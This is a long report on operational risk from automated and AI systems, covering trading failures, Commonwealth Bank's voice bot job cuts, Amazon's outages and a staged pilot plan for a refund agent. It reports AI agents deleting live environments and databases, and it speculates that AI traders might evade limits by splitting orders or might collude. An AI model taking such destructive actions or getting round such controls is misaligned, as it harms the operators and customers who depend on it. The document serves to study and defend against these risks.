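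Citigroup had an earlier warning about the same desk. In May 2018, the desk was handling rejected orders in a system that did not rank them by size or urgency. It missed half of a large client trade until the market closed, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The regulator also found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems separately, without following an order through all of them. Such a test might have shown that a mistaken order could pass from one system to the next with most of its value intact.

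### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Trading firms now generally release their algorithms more cautiously than Knight did. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms and found that all of them had adequate controls to check orders before they reached the market. The firms introduced algorithms gradually, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. When they moved an established algorithm to a new market, they reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one.

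The FCA also found weaknesses that resemble Knight's. Some firms had no formal written procedures for releasing algorithms, and it was often unclear who was responsible for important steps. Some tested algorithms in too narrow a range of market conditions. At some firms, a few staff had to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse. The FCA required two firms to attest that they were making progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review covered only ten firms, which the FCA chose, so the results may not hold for the whole industry.

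The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), reviewed firms' automatic controls after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, presumably the one that coincided with Citigroup's order. ESMA (2026) found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. Its non-binding guidance addresses the faults at both Knight and Citigroup.

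ESMA expects firms to prevent loops by comparing the running total of child orders with the original order, the check Knight's router lacked. It also recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. If Citigroup's trader had needed to do this for 711 warnings, the trader might have given up and looked for the mistake. Repeated warnings should also alert the staff who monitor trading.

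ESMA says that an independent risk team must monitor trading alongside the trader in charge, and that an IT department does not count because it lacks the authority and tools to challenge a trader. At Knight, the technology team was left to deal with the failure largely by itself.

### AI in trading

Some firms already use AI to decide what to trade. ESMA describes systems in which machine learning, including generative AI, produces a trading signal and conventional software turns it into orders, often with no human involved. It tells firms to account for these signals when they set their limits. Because conventional software places the orders, a limit in that software still works when the AI is wrong for reasons nobody understands.

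An AI trader could also get around a poorly designed limit. ESMA says human traders must not be able to evade a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces, and an AI system that learns which orders succeed might discover the same trick. Limits on the running total would make that harder. ESMA is also concerned that many small adjustments to a model could add up to a significant untested change, and it suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining.

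Regulators are now discussing agents that trade with more freedom. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, thinks such agents could collude and make prices more volatile. A firm's own limits offer little protection against collusion, because each agent could stay within its limits while the group distorts the market. The US futures regulator scheduled a panel for 28 October on whether and how its rules should apply to autonomous agents, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

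Human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of agents going rogue and the value of personal relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Knight's losses show that worrying about rogue agents is reasonable, since even much simpler software can go wrong.

The Bank of England is also exploring kill switches for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Stopping one faulty agent would usually be safe, but stopping many at once could remove the buyers that other investors need during a crash. EU rules already require each firm to be able to shut down its own algorithms without causing market disorder. If many firms rely on similar agents, a regulator would have to test whether they could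 all shut down on the same day.

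## AI agents in companies: Commonwealth Bank's voice bot and Amazon's coding tools

Regulators want to be able to switch off trading agents, but a company that switches off an agent may also need people to take over its work. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, but about three weeks later it admitted that it still needed them. That December, one of Amazon's online services went down for 13 hours after engineers let an AI coding agent make changes to it. The problem was that the agent had broad permissions and nobody else had to approve its changes.

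### The voice bot and the 45 jobs

The bot started answering the bank's customer enquiry line in June 2025. It asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said automating simple queries freed its staff for harder ones.

Reuters (2025) reported in late July that Commonwealth Bank had confirmed the 45 job cuts. The Finance Sector Union counted 90 lost jobs in its release *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, but linked only 45 of them to the voice bot. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to a union statement cited in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

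Even if that figure was right, it does not obviously justify 45 job cuts. It comes to about nine calls per working day for each job. If each call took ten minutes including the paperwork, 2,000 calls a week would occupy about nine people working 38 hours each. To keep 45 people busy, each call would have to take more than 50 minutes. But the bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, and the bank may have had other reasons for the cuts.

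### Who answered the phones

Members of the Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising. In the union's *WIN*, they described managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer. The bank needed to know how many calls would be left for its staff, which depended only partly on the bot.

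A small job cut can cause long queues when staff are already busy. The bank had about 2,400 contact centre staff, according to Information Age, so 45 jobs were just under 2% of them. Suppose staff spend 95% of their time on calls. If the bank cuts 2% of them and calls rise by 3%, the rest will be busy 99.8% of the time, and the queue will rarely clear. The 45 jobs were all in one part of the bank, so the cut there was probably deeper than 2%.

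Overtime and team leaders can fill such a gap for a while, but they are also the backup the bank would need if the bot broke down. A team leader answering calls has less time to help colleagues or notice that the bot is sending customers to the wrong place.

The union accused the bank of hiding its call figures and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Neither side has said publicly how long customers waited, so it is unclear how much the service suffered.

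### What the bank admitted

The bank reversed the decision in August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were therefore not redundant. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* reports that the bank apologised and let the 45 employees choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank or leave.

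That statement mentions neither call volumes nor the bot's performance. The Finance Sector Union says management also admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. If so, the bank misjudged future demand, and the bot may have worked as intended. The bot had been live for at most eight weeks when the bank announced the cuts, which was too short a time to show whether a rise in calls would last.

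The bank could recover quickly because the employees were still available. But a job offer does not always restore a team to what it was. In *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*, Rose describes how Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, confronted the bank's leaders at its annual meeting. She had worked at the bank for 25 years and spent the last few writing scripts for its "Bumblebee" chatbot and testing its replies. She said that some people had been offered different jobs from the ones they had lost. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, replied that the bank had "made a mistake".

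Someone with Sullivan's experience would be especially useful during a failure, because she knew what customers asked and how the chatbot tended to answer. A staffing plan that counts only how many people can take calls would not account for that knowledge.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed course at a later stage. Information Age reports that it rehired some of its customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots. Rehiring is usually slower than cancelling a job cut, because former employees may have found other work and new ones need training. Klarna rehired only some of its staff, so its chatbots presumably still did part of the work.

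Commonwealth Bank has kept expanding its use of AI. In July 2026 it announced plans to extend an agent that directs customers to the right support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. In November, the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of questioning in parliament about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

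### What Amazon's agent could do

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up that ran Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS.

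Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers involved did not need this approval. Amazon replied that by default Kiro requests authorisation before any action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

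By default, Kiro requests approval from the engineer using it. That engineer wants the problem solved and may have seen the tool get many earlier changes right, which encourages automation complacency. A colleague who has to approve the change looks at it afresh.

This review would have been short, like the second check that Knight Capital lacked. The reviewer would have had one proposed change to judge, and a plan to delete a live environment is hard to overlook.

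### Amazon's case against blaming the AI

Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report. GeekWire later added a clarification from an AWS spokesperson about the second outage.

| Disputed point | Employees quoted by the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December outage | Engineers let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" | User error: someone had set up access permissions wrongly, which could happen with any tool or with manual work |
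| Seriousness | "Small but entirely foreseeable" | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer enquiries about it |
| A second outage | An earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool | It happened outside AWS, and the report that it affected AWS is false |
| Whether AI makes mistakes more common | Some staff doubted the tools' usefulness because of the risk of error | Amazon has seen no evidence that it does |

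Amazon's argument is sound but incomplete. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, and narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion in either case. But if the employees' account is right, the outage also happened because the agent chose a drastic solution, which an engineer working by hand might not have considered.

To show whether AI makes mistakes more common, Amazon would have to compare outages per thousand changes with and without AI, adjusting for the difficulty of the changes. Without that comparison, the absence of evidence that AI increases mistakes means little. The employees' examples don't show that it does either, because people also make plenty of mistakes without AI.

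In *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, Landymore objects that Amazon blames employees for using tools it urges them to use. The company had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. This criticism of management is fair, though a company can encourage people to use a tool and still expect them to limit the tool's access.

The two sides dispute the cause but agree that Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Those measures were a small burden compared with the risk of a similar deletion in a more important service. Cost Explorer only displays information, so customers could manage without it for 13 hours, but many could not have managed that long if the agent had deleted a database their own services relied on.

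### The shop outages of March 2026

In early March, Amazon's shop went down for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 reported problems to an outage tracker, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon blamed a faulty software release.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called engineers to a meeting about recent outages at Amazon's shop. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that single faults did widespread damage. The note listed changes made with generative AI among the factors. The newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that this reference had been removed before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, covers both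 this reporting and Amazon's denials.

Amazon said only one of the incidents it reviewed had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It called the meeting routine and said the newspaper had since corrected some of its claims.

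Amazon says that an engineer in that incident trusted the AI tool's advice and acted on it, and that the tool changed nothing itself. This is an example of automation bias. Tighter permissions for the tool would not have helped, although tighter permissions for the engineer might have limited the damage. A second reviewer could have caught the mistake, but probably not by asking the same tool, which would have relied on the same wiki.

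The sources also disagree about which reviews followed. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer to approve any change made with AI. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of the company's most important systems. During that period, engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule covered all changes, whether or not they involved AI.

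### Did job cuts make the outages worse?

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several of its engineers told the Financial Times that, because of job cuts, their units had to handle more "Sev2" incidents each day. These incidents need a quick response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

The engineers could be describing a rise in incidents, or the same number of incidents handled by fewer people. The second could be true even if Amazon is right that the cuts did not cause more outages, and it would weaken human backup because each engineer would have less time for each incident.

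The timing of the outages does little to show whether the job cuts contributed to them. The December outage came after the October cuts, and the March outages came after both rounds, but Amazon was also changing its tools and software over those months. Amazon could test for a link by comparing the number of incidents, and the time taken to fix them, between teams that lost people and similar teams that did not.

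### Why the remedies differ

The bank's problem needs a different remedy from Amazon's December outage. Narrowing the voice bot's permissions would not have helped the bank answer more calls, while extra engineers at Amazon would have prevented the deletion only if one of them had to approve it first.

The online retailer could make either mistake without the other. If it kept all ten clerks but gave the refund agent an account that could delete order records, a deletion would leave the clerks with no records to check claims against, so they could not decide them. If it limited the agent to refunds below £50 but kept only one clerk, no single wrong refund would cost much, but the clerk could not clear the queue alone when the agent stopped.

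People also have less time to respond to a deletion, which can be over before anyone has read the first alert. The bank's problem grew over weeks, so it could still keep its staff after the union complained.

### Agents that deleted data in 2026

In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). In July, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and the developer's backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). In October, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of a television show weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

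A kill switch could not have helped much in the April case, since hardly anyone could have noticed the deletion and pressed it within nine seconds. A company has to prevent such a deletion by restricting what the agent can do or requiring approval, or else be able to restore the data. The July case shows that backups can be incomplete.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such accidents, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them. The count doesn't show how often they happen, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period.

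Some failures last much longer because nobody is monitoring them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI coding project without noticing for nearly five months. If the spending was steady, it came to about $12,000 a day, and an automatic limit of $50,000 would have stopped the project within a week, even with no one watching the bills.

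### How many changes people can review

More human review does not always help. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) quotes Amazon's top security engineer as saying that "humans are not terribly consistent". The engineer argues that human approval of AI actions becomes unreliable when people do it repeatedly.

This fits awkwardly with the peer review that Amazon made mandatory after the December outage, but the two can be reconciled. An engineer who reviews 200 changes a day for two minutes each will spend more than six and a half hours on them, and will probably start approving them without much thought. If only five of those changes could delete data or interrupt a service, the engineer could spend 20 minutes on each of the five and finish in under two hours. The company would then need automatic tests for the other 195 and a reliable way to tell which changes are dangerous.

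### Companies that report success

Failures get more news coverage than uneventful use, so the cases above are weak evidence of how often agents fail. Amazon has also published an account of a success. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026), by an Amazon engineer, describes how thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of code in a product that imitates AWS services on a developer's own computer. Amazon released the product in November 2026.

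That is strong evidence that agents can now write a whole product, but weaker evidence that they can safely change live systems with fewer people on standby. An agent's mistake in unreleased code doesn't interrupt anyone's service, and Amazon could presumably check the emulator's responses against those of the real services. It is also unclear how many people supervised the work.

Amazon has also revised its guidelines for software engineers, which now put more weight on results for customers than on how much AI engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). That gives engineers less reason to hand a task to an agent just to meet a target.

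Other companies have made much larger cuts than Commonwealth Bank and say they can manage. The software company Salesforce cut 4,000 support jobs, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he needed fewer people. The payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, in February 2026, and Jack Dorsey, who runs it, attributed the cuts to AI productivity gains. Both companies may be right, but these statements cannot show whether customers wait longer or whether the remaining staff could cope if the AI failed.

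Some evidence also suggests that the remaining staff have less time to spare. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a company that makes software for monitoring employees. After workers adopted AI tools, the time they spent on email and messaging more than doubled, and their time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Other changes at work may explain part of this. If the AI tools did cause it, a team of the same size would have less attention to give to an emergency than before.

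A smaller trial could provide better evidence at less risk. In October 2026, Southern Cross Credit Union in Australia assigned a voice agent to answer account balance requests, according to iTnews' *Southern Cross Credit Union asks AI agent to handle account balance requests*. If the agent can read balances but not move money, its worst mistakes are probably giving a customer the wrong balance or disclosing a customer's balance to someone else. The credit union could measure how often each happens, and how many callers still ask for a person, before deciding how many staff it needs.

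## How to pilot an AI agent and keep the ability to recover

Like Southern Cross Credit Union, the online retailer can test its agent before it decides how many staff to keep. The plan below uses invented numbers, which a real company would replace with its own.

The retailer still has 1,000 requests a day and ten clerks. Each clerk decides 100 in an eight-hour day, or 12.5 an hour. Of the requests, 600 are for less than £50. The retailer expects the agent to pay about 500 of these, worth £24 on average, and to refer the other 100 to clerks. The agent may not refuse a request, so a clerk looks at every one it would have refused. A loss of £20,000 counts as serious.

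| Stage | What the agent may do | Clerks on refunds | Move on if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Read requests and orders, and log its verdicts | 10 | At most 20 of 3,000 payments are wrong, with no serious error | The agent fails or changes: restart the count |
| Approval of each action | Draft refunds under £50, which a clerk releases one by one | 10 | 5,000 drafts contain no serious error, and clerks catch at least 54 of 60 planted errors | A draft contains a serious error |
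| Live control, whole team on standby | Pay refunds under £50, starting with 5% of them | 10 | Four weeks at full volume meet the shadow mode standard, and two rehearsals succeed | There is a serious error or near miss, or three wrong payments in a day's sample of 50 |
| Live control, smaller team | The same | 7, with 3 on call | Eight weeks meet all the earlier standards | Clerks catch fewer than 54 of 60 planted errors, or a rehearsal fails: return to 10 clerks |

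A serious error means paying the wrong person, paying twice for one order or revealing a customer's data to someone else.

Each step changes either the agent's authority or the staffing, not both. Suppose the seven clerks in the last stage catch only 50 of 60 planted errors, when the ten had caught 56. The agent's authority has not changed, so the retailer looks at how the clerks work and finds that they leave the checks until the last hour of the day, when they are tired. It brings back the other three clerks and moves the checks to the morning, then tries again with seven, who now catch 55. If the retailer had also raised the agent's limit to £200 that week, the larger refunds might have been harder to check, and it could not have told which change caused the drop.

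After the last stage, the retailer can raise the limit while keeping seven clerks, or cut the team again while keeping the limit at £50.

### How many cases a stage needs

Last year's audit found that clerks wrongly paid about 1% of small refunds, so the retailer wants the agent's error rate to be below 1%. Two auditors check 3,000 of the payments the agent would have made, without seeing its verdict or the clerk's. The agent passes if they find 20 or fewer wrong payments. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would average 30 and pass less than 4% of the time. One with a rate of 0.5% would pass about nine times in ten. One with a rate of 0.8% would usually fail, and the retailer would need a larger sample to show that it is better than the clerks.

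The agent would produce 3,000 payments in six days, but the auditors spread their sample over four weeks because errors often share a cause that may not arise in a quiet week.

In the first run they find 34 wrong payments. In most of these, a customer returned one item from a bundle and the agent refunded the whole bundle. The retailer corrects the agent's instructions and audits 3,000 new cases, because it had used the old ones to decide what to fix. This time 14 are wrong, and the agent moves to the next stage.

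Serious errors are harder to rule out. If clerks find none in 5,000 drafts during the approval stage, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06% on the error rate, or 0.075% if clerks recognise only 80% of such errors. At 500 payments a day, either limit still allows about one serious error every three working days. To show that the rate is below one a year, the retailer would need 375,000 payments without a serious error, which would take three years. It cannot wait that long, so it has to limit the harm that a rare error can do.

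### Whether clerks are really checking

Critics of the approval stage often object that people soon approve everything. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, reports a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show whether people are approving requests without judging them, because 93% of the requests may have deserved approval.

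The best evidence on how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with the company's models. By default, its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action. New users turned approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

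That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of watchfulness, because users have more occasion to interrupt an agent that no longer pauses for approval. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only about a third of interruptions, and another 17% came because the agent was slow or doing too much. The study does not show how many mistakes users missed. It also found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and both figures are upper limits. Most of the evidence on experienced users comes from software engineering, where people can test the result in a way that a clerk issuing a refund can't.

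The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital-sector agency, IMDA, suggests that companies track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long reviews take. A low rejection rate or short reviews may mean that reviewers are approving actions without thought, or just that the agent is good.

The retailer can tell these apart by planting errors. Over two weeks, it mixes 60 wrong drafts in with the real ones, and the software blocks payment if a clerk releases a planted one. The clerks pass if they catch at least 54. If their true catch rate were 80%, they would pass only about 3% of the time. The test is strict, since a team that catches 90% would still fail about four times in ten.

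In the first two weeks the clerks catch 47, and their average time per draft falls from 40 seconds to 9. The retailer then changes the screen so that clerks see the customer's message and the delivery record, and enter their own verdict before they see the agent's. They catch 56 of the next 60 planted errors. Without the planted errors, the retailer would have known only that the clerks had become faster.

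So the objection is valid against permanent approval, but the retailer uses approval only for a few weeks, while it learns how real customers respond, and then relies on sampling and limits. Utah's prescription pilot suggests that a 10% sample would be too small for blood thinners, but here a missed error usually costs no more than £50.

### A small release first

Software engineers often start with a canary release. They give a new version to a small share of users, compare the results with everyone else's, and widen the release if they see no difference.

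The retailer randomly picks 5% of the refunds that the agent could pay, or 25 a day, and lets the agent pay them by itself. Clerks still approve the rest one by one, so the retailer can compare the two groups. After a week without trouble, the share rises to 25%, and a week later to 100%.

A canary release can reveal gross faults, including some that earlier stages could not. The first week contains only 125 payments, so even a week with no errors is compatible with an error rate of 2.4%. In the retailer's first week, the payment system is slow to confirm some refunds, and the agent sends three of them again. The payment system rejects the duplicates, so nobody is paid twice. The retailer counts this as a near miss, goes back to requiring approvals for a week and fixes the agent.

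At full volume, clerks check 50 random payments every day. If the agent had an error rate of 0.5%, a day's sample would contain at least three wrong payments about once in two years. If a fault made a tenth of payments wrong, clerks would find at least three in the first day's sample nearly nine times in ten, provided they recognised the errors. While all ten clerks are still on refunds, those with time to spare check another 100 payments a day, for a total of 3,000 in four weeks.

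### The most the retailer can lose

The payment system, which the agent cannot alter, limits the agent to £50 per refund, 100 refunds an hour and £15,000 in total a day. It also holds each payment for two hours before sending it.

At worst, the agent pays £50 to the wrong person a hundred times an hour, which is £5,000 an hour. The largest possible loss is then

£5,000 × (hours until someone stops the agent − 2), up to £15,000 a day.

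If someone stops the agent within two hours, the retailer can cancel every payment and loses nothing. After five hours, the loss has reached the daily limit. A normal day's refunds come to £12,000, so on busy days some refunds exceed the limit and go to clerks. A limit of twice the normal total would be more convenient, but it would allow a loss of £24,000 in one day.

A smaller fault could continue for several days without reaching any limit. If 50 of each day's 500 payments were wrong, the loss would be at most £2,500 a day, because each payment is capped at £50. Even if clerks recognised only 80% of the errors they saw, they would find at least one in the first day's sample about 98% of the time.

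The two-hour wait allows time to reverse a payment. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study appeared to be irreversible, but a refund agent's main job is to pay, and IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. If the retailer required approval for every refund, clerks would have to keep approving them indefinitely. The £50 limit follows a looser arrangement that IMDA also describes, in which a person approves only payments above a set amount.

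Terminal 3, one of the companies in the Singaporean framework, uses a similar limit for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything the director has not authorised. Payroll is easier to cap than refunds, because a company knows in advance roughly what it will pay.

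The retailer's kill switch withdraws the agent's permission to make payments and cancels pending ones. It does not depend on the agent obeying an instruction to stop. The agent's account can read order records but not change them, and it has no access to the switch or the limit settings. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit badly configured settings, and to test the controls before use.

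A switch that stops everything can do needless harm. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns in *AI-IRS* that organisations may suspend far too much of a system if they cannot see how far a fault extends. The retailer therefore lets clerks stop either the whole agent or only its refunds for one group of products, such as phone accessories. When in doubt, they stop the whole agent, because a few hours without automatic refunds do little harm.

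All these limits depend on someone being there to respond. The payment system therefore blocks the agent whenever no clerk is logged in, so that a fault can't continue through a weekend. IMDA recommends more generally that systems refuse actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

### Staff for the worst hour

On an ordinary day in the last stage, people decide the 400 larger requests and the 100 that the agent refers, and they check 50 payments. If a check takes as long as a decision, this is enough work for 5.5 clerks, so seven clerks would be busy 79% of the time.

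The retailer also has to plan for the hour when everything goes wrong together. Its busiest hour last year brought 200 requests. If the agent were off, the retailer would need 16 clerks to keep up, more than it has ever had. But most refunds can wait until the next day. Suppose one customer in five needs an answer within the hour. One clerk must also stop the agent, and another must trace its recent payments. The number needed is

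200 × 0.2 ÷ 12.5 + 2 = 5.2,

or six clerks. Seven are enough, with one to spare for illness.

Without the agent, seven clerks would leave 300 of the day's 1,000 requests undecided, and the queue would grow every day, much as it did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout. The other three clerks therefore stay on call. They do other work in the company, can return within an hour, and spend one day a month on refunds to stay in practice.

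The retailer could reduce this backup by paying all claims under £10 without checking them during an outage. If that removed 150 requests a day, and 5% of them were invalid and worth £6 each, it would lose about £45 a day and need one fewer clerk on call. This works only for short outages, before customers learn that nobody is checking.

### Rehearsed takeovers

The figures for staff and losses depend on how fast people respond, which the retailer can measure only by practising. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes how Google's engineers re-create past failures in role-play exercises called the Wheel of Misfortune. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute exercise about a fictional AI system in trouble, according to its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). An hour of discussion is a quick way to find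 out who thinks they are in charge, but it can't show whether the switch works.

So the retailer also holds unannounced rehearsals during working hours. A technician feeds the agent false delivery records for test orders, which cause it to approve invalid claims. The clerks have to notice the errors, stop the agent, decide incoming requests themselves and cancel the invalid payments.

In the first rehearsal, held at lunchtime, a clerk notices the problem after 20 minutes. Stopping the agent takes another 25 minutes because only the supervisor has access to the switch, and she is out. In those 45 minutes, the agent could have approved £3,750 of wrong payments at the maximum rate, though the two-hour wait would have prevented the loss. The retailer then gives every clerk access to the switch. In the next rehearsal, the clerks notice the problem after six minutes and stop the agent a minute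 later.

A later rehearsal tests the three people on call, and one of them, who has moved to an evening shift, doesn't come. The staffing plan still lists ten clerks, but only nine could take over.

The retailer also rehearses a rollback on a test server, using current orders. An earlier version may no longer be safe to run, as Knight Capital discovered. The retailer repeats the rehearsals every three months and holds one on a day when colleagues are covering for clerks on leave. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend running drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, and checking containment before an agent resumes work.

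### What published guidance leaves open

Most of the plan follows IMDA's advice. Its framework recommends releasing agents gradually, by limiting who uses them, which tools they have and which systems they can reach. It also warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand, which would leave a company unable to do that work when an agent fails. But it does not suggest how many people should stay on standby, how many cases each stage needs or when to cut staff. That is reasonable for guidance that covers every industry, though it means each company has to decide these things itself.

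The framework's case studies can also help a company decide where to start. Dayos, a software company, scored its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos uses live control, approval and a ban at the same time for different requests, while the retailer moves one kind of request through the stages in turn. The retailer could combine the two approaches by keeping larger refunds in shadow mode while the agent pays the small ones.

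GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, released coding agents to its own staff first, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It then began to extend them to other agencies. During the rollout, it found that constant approval requests tired people, so, like the retailer, it replaced some approvals with limits, letting agents run some commands freely inside a protected environment.

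In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working on its guidance, and a company that starts a pilot now can't wait for it to finish. The ten practices that NIST published with the NSA and CISA are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They focus on agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. They would not usually cover an agent that misreads a delivery record and pays a wrong refund, but they would cover one that made unauthorised payments. A workshop in May covered managing AI incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents as future work. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promotes technical standards that industry develops, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management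 Systems* (2026) continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and receive permissions.

### When a better model arrives

The agent may also change faster than the guidance. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

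A company that gave such projects to this agent would still have to reject or repair more than half of the results. Small refunds are much narrower tasks, so the score does not predict the retailer's error rate. The sixteenfold rise in scores over about a year matters more for the plan. An agent that fails shadow mode this spring might pass with a new model in the autumn, so the retailer should keep its audited cases to screen new models quickly.

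The retailer still has to treat a new model as a new agent. In Anthropic's table, two other leading models score about 21%, half the score of Fable 5.2, so switching models can change performance greatly. The retailer freezes the version during each stage and asks its supplier for notice of updates. A new version goes through shadow mode on fresh requests while the old one keeps paying refunds.

### Does the plan cost too much?

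The retailer needs 20 weeks to reach the smaller team, including the repeated stages. If a clerk costs £150 a day, keeping three extra clerks for 100 working days costs £45,000. The two audits in shadow mode take 60 working days in total and cost another £9,000. Once the three clerks do other useful work, the retailer gains £112,500 a year, minus the cost of the agent. The plan therefore costs about half of the first year's gain.

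The plan saves too little in ordinary errors to justify its cost on those savings alone. Before the retailer fixed the bundle fault, the agent would have wrongly paid about £136 a day. The clerks, at their 1% error rate, would have wrongly paid £120 on the same refunds.

The plan is mainly useful for preventing a large loss. For refunds under £50, most of that protection comes from the payment limits, the kill switch and the rehearsals, which are cheap, so the retailer could reasonably shorten shadow mode to two weeks and accept weaker evidence. It should be more cautious about shortening the stages if it raises the limit to £500, because the agent could then approve £50,000 of wrong payments an hour. To keep the loss below £20,000, the retailer would have to allow fewer payments or lengthen the wait.

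At a small company that gets 50 requests a day, the agent might make 25 payments a day, so reaching 3,000 cases would take almost six months. The company would do better to have a clerk check all 25 payments every day, which takes about two hours.

### The cost of going slowly

Delay also hurts people who would have benefited. If the agent pays small refunds a day sooner than the clerks, a 100-day delay makes 50,000 refunds a day late. That is a nuisance, but in medicine or on the roads, delaying a useful system can lead to deaths. Some patients in Utah may get no medicine while they wait for a doctor, and Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

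This is a good argument against stages that last longer than the evidence requires. A retailer that fixes its conditions in advance should move on as soon as the agent meets them and go back if the agent fails. It can also give customers some of the benefit sooner. Clerks can release drafts faster than they can decide claims from scratch, so customers gain during the approval stage. The canary release can start with the customers who need their money most, as long as the retailer assesses them separately from the random group.

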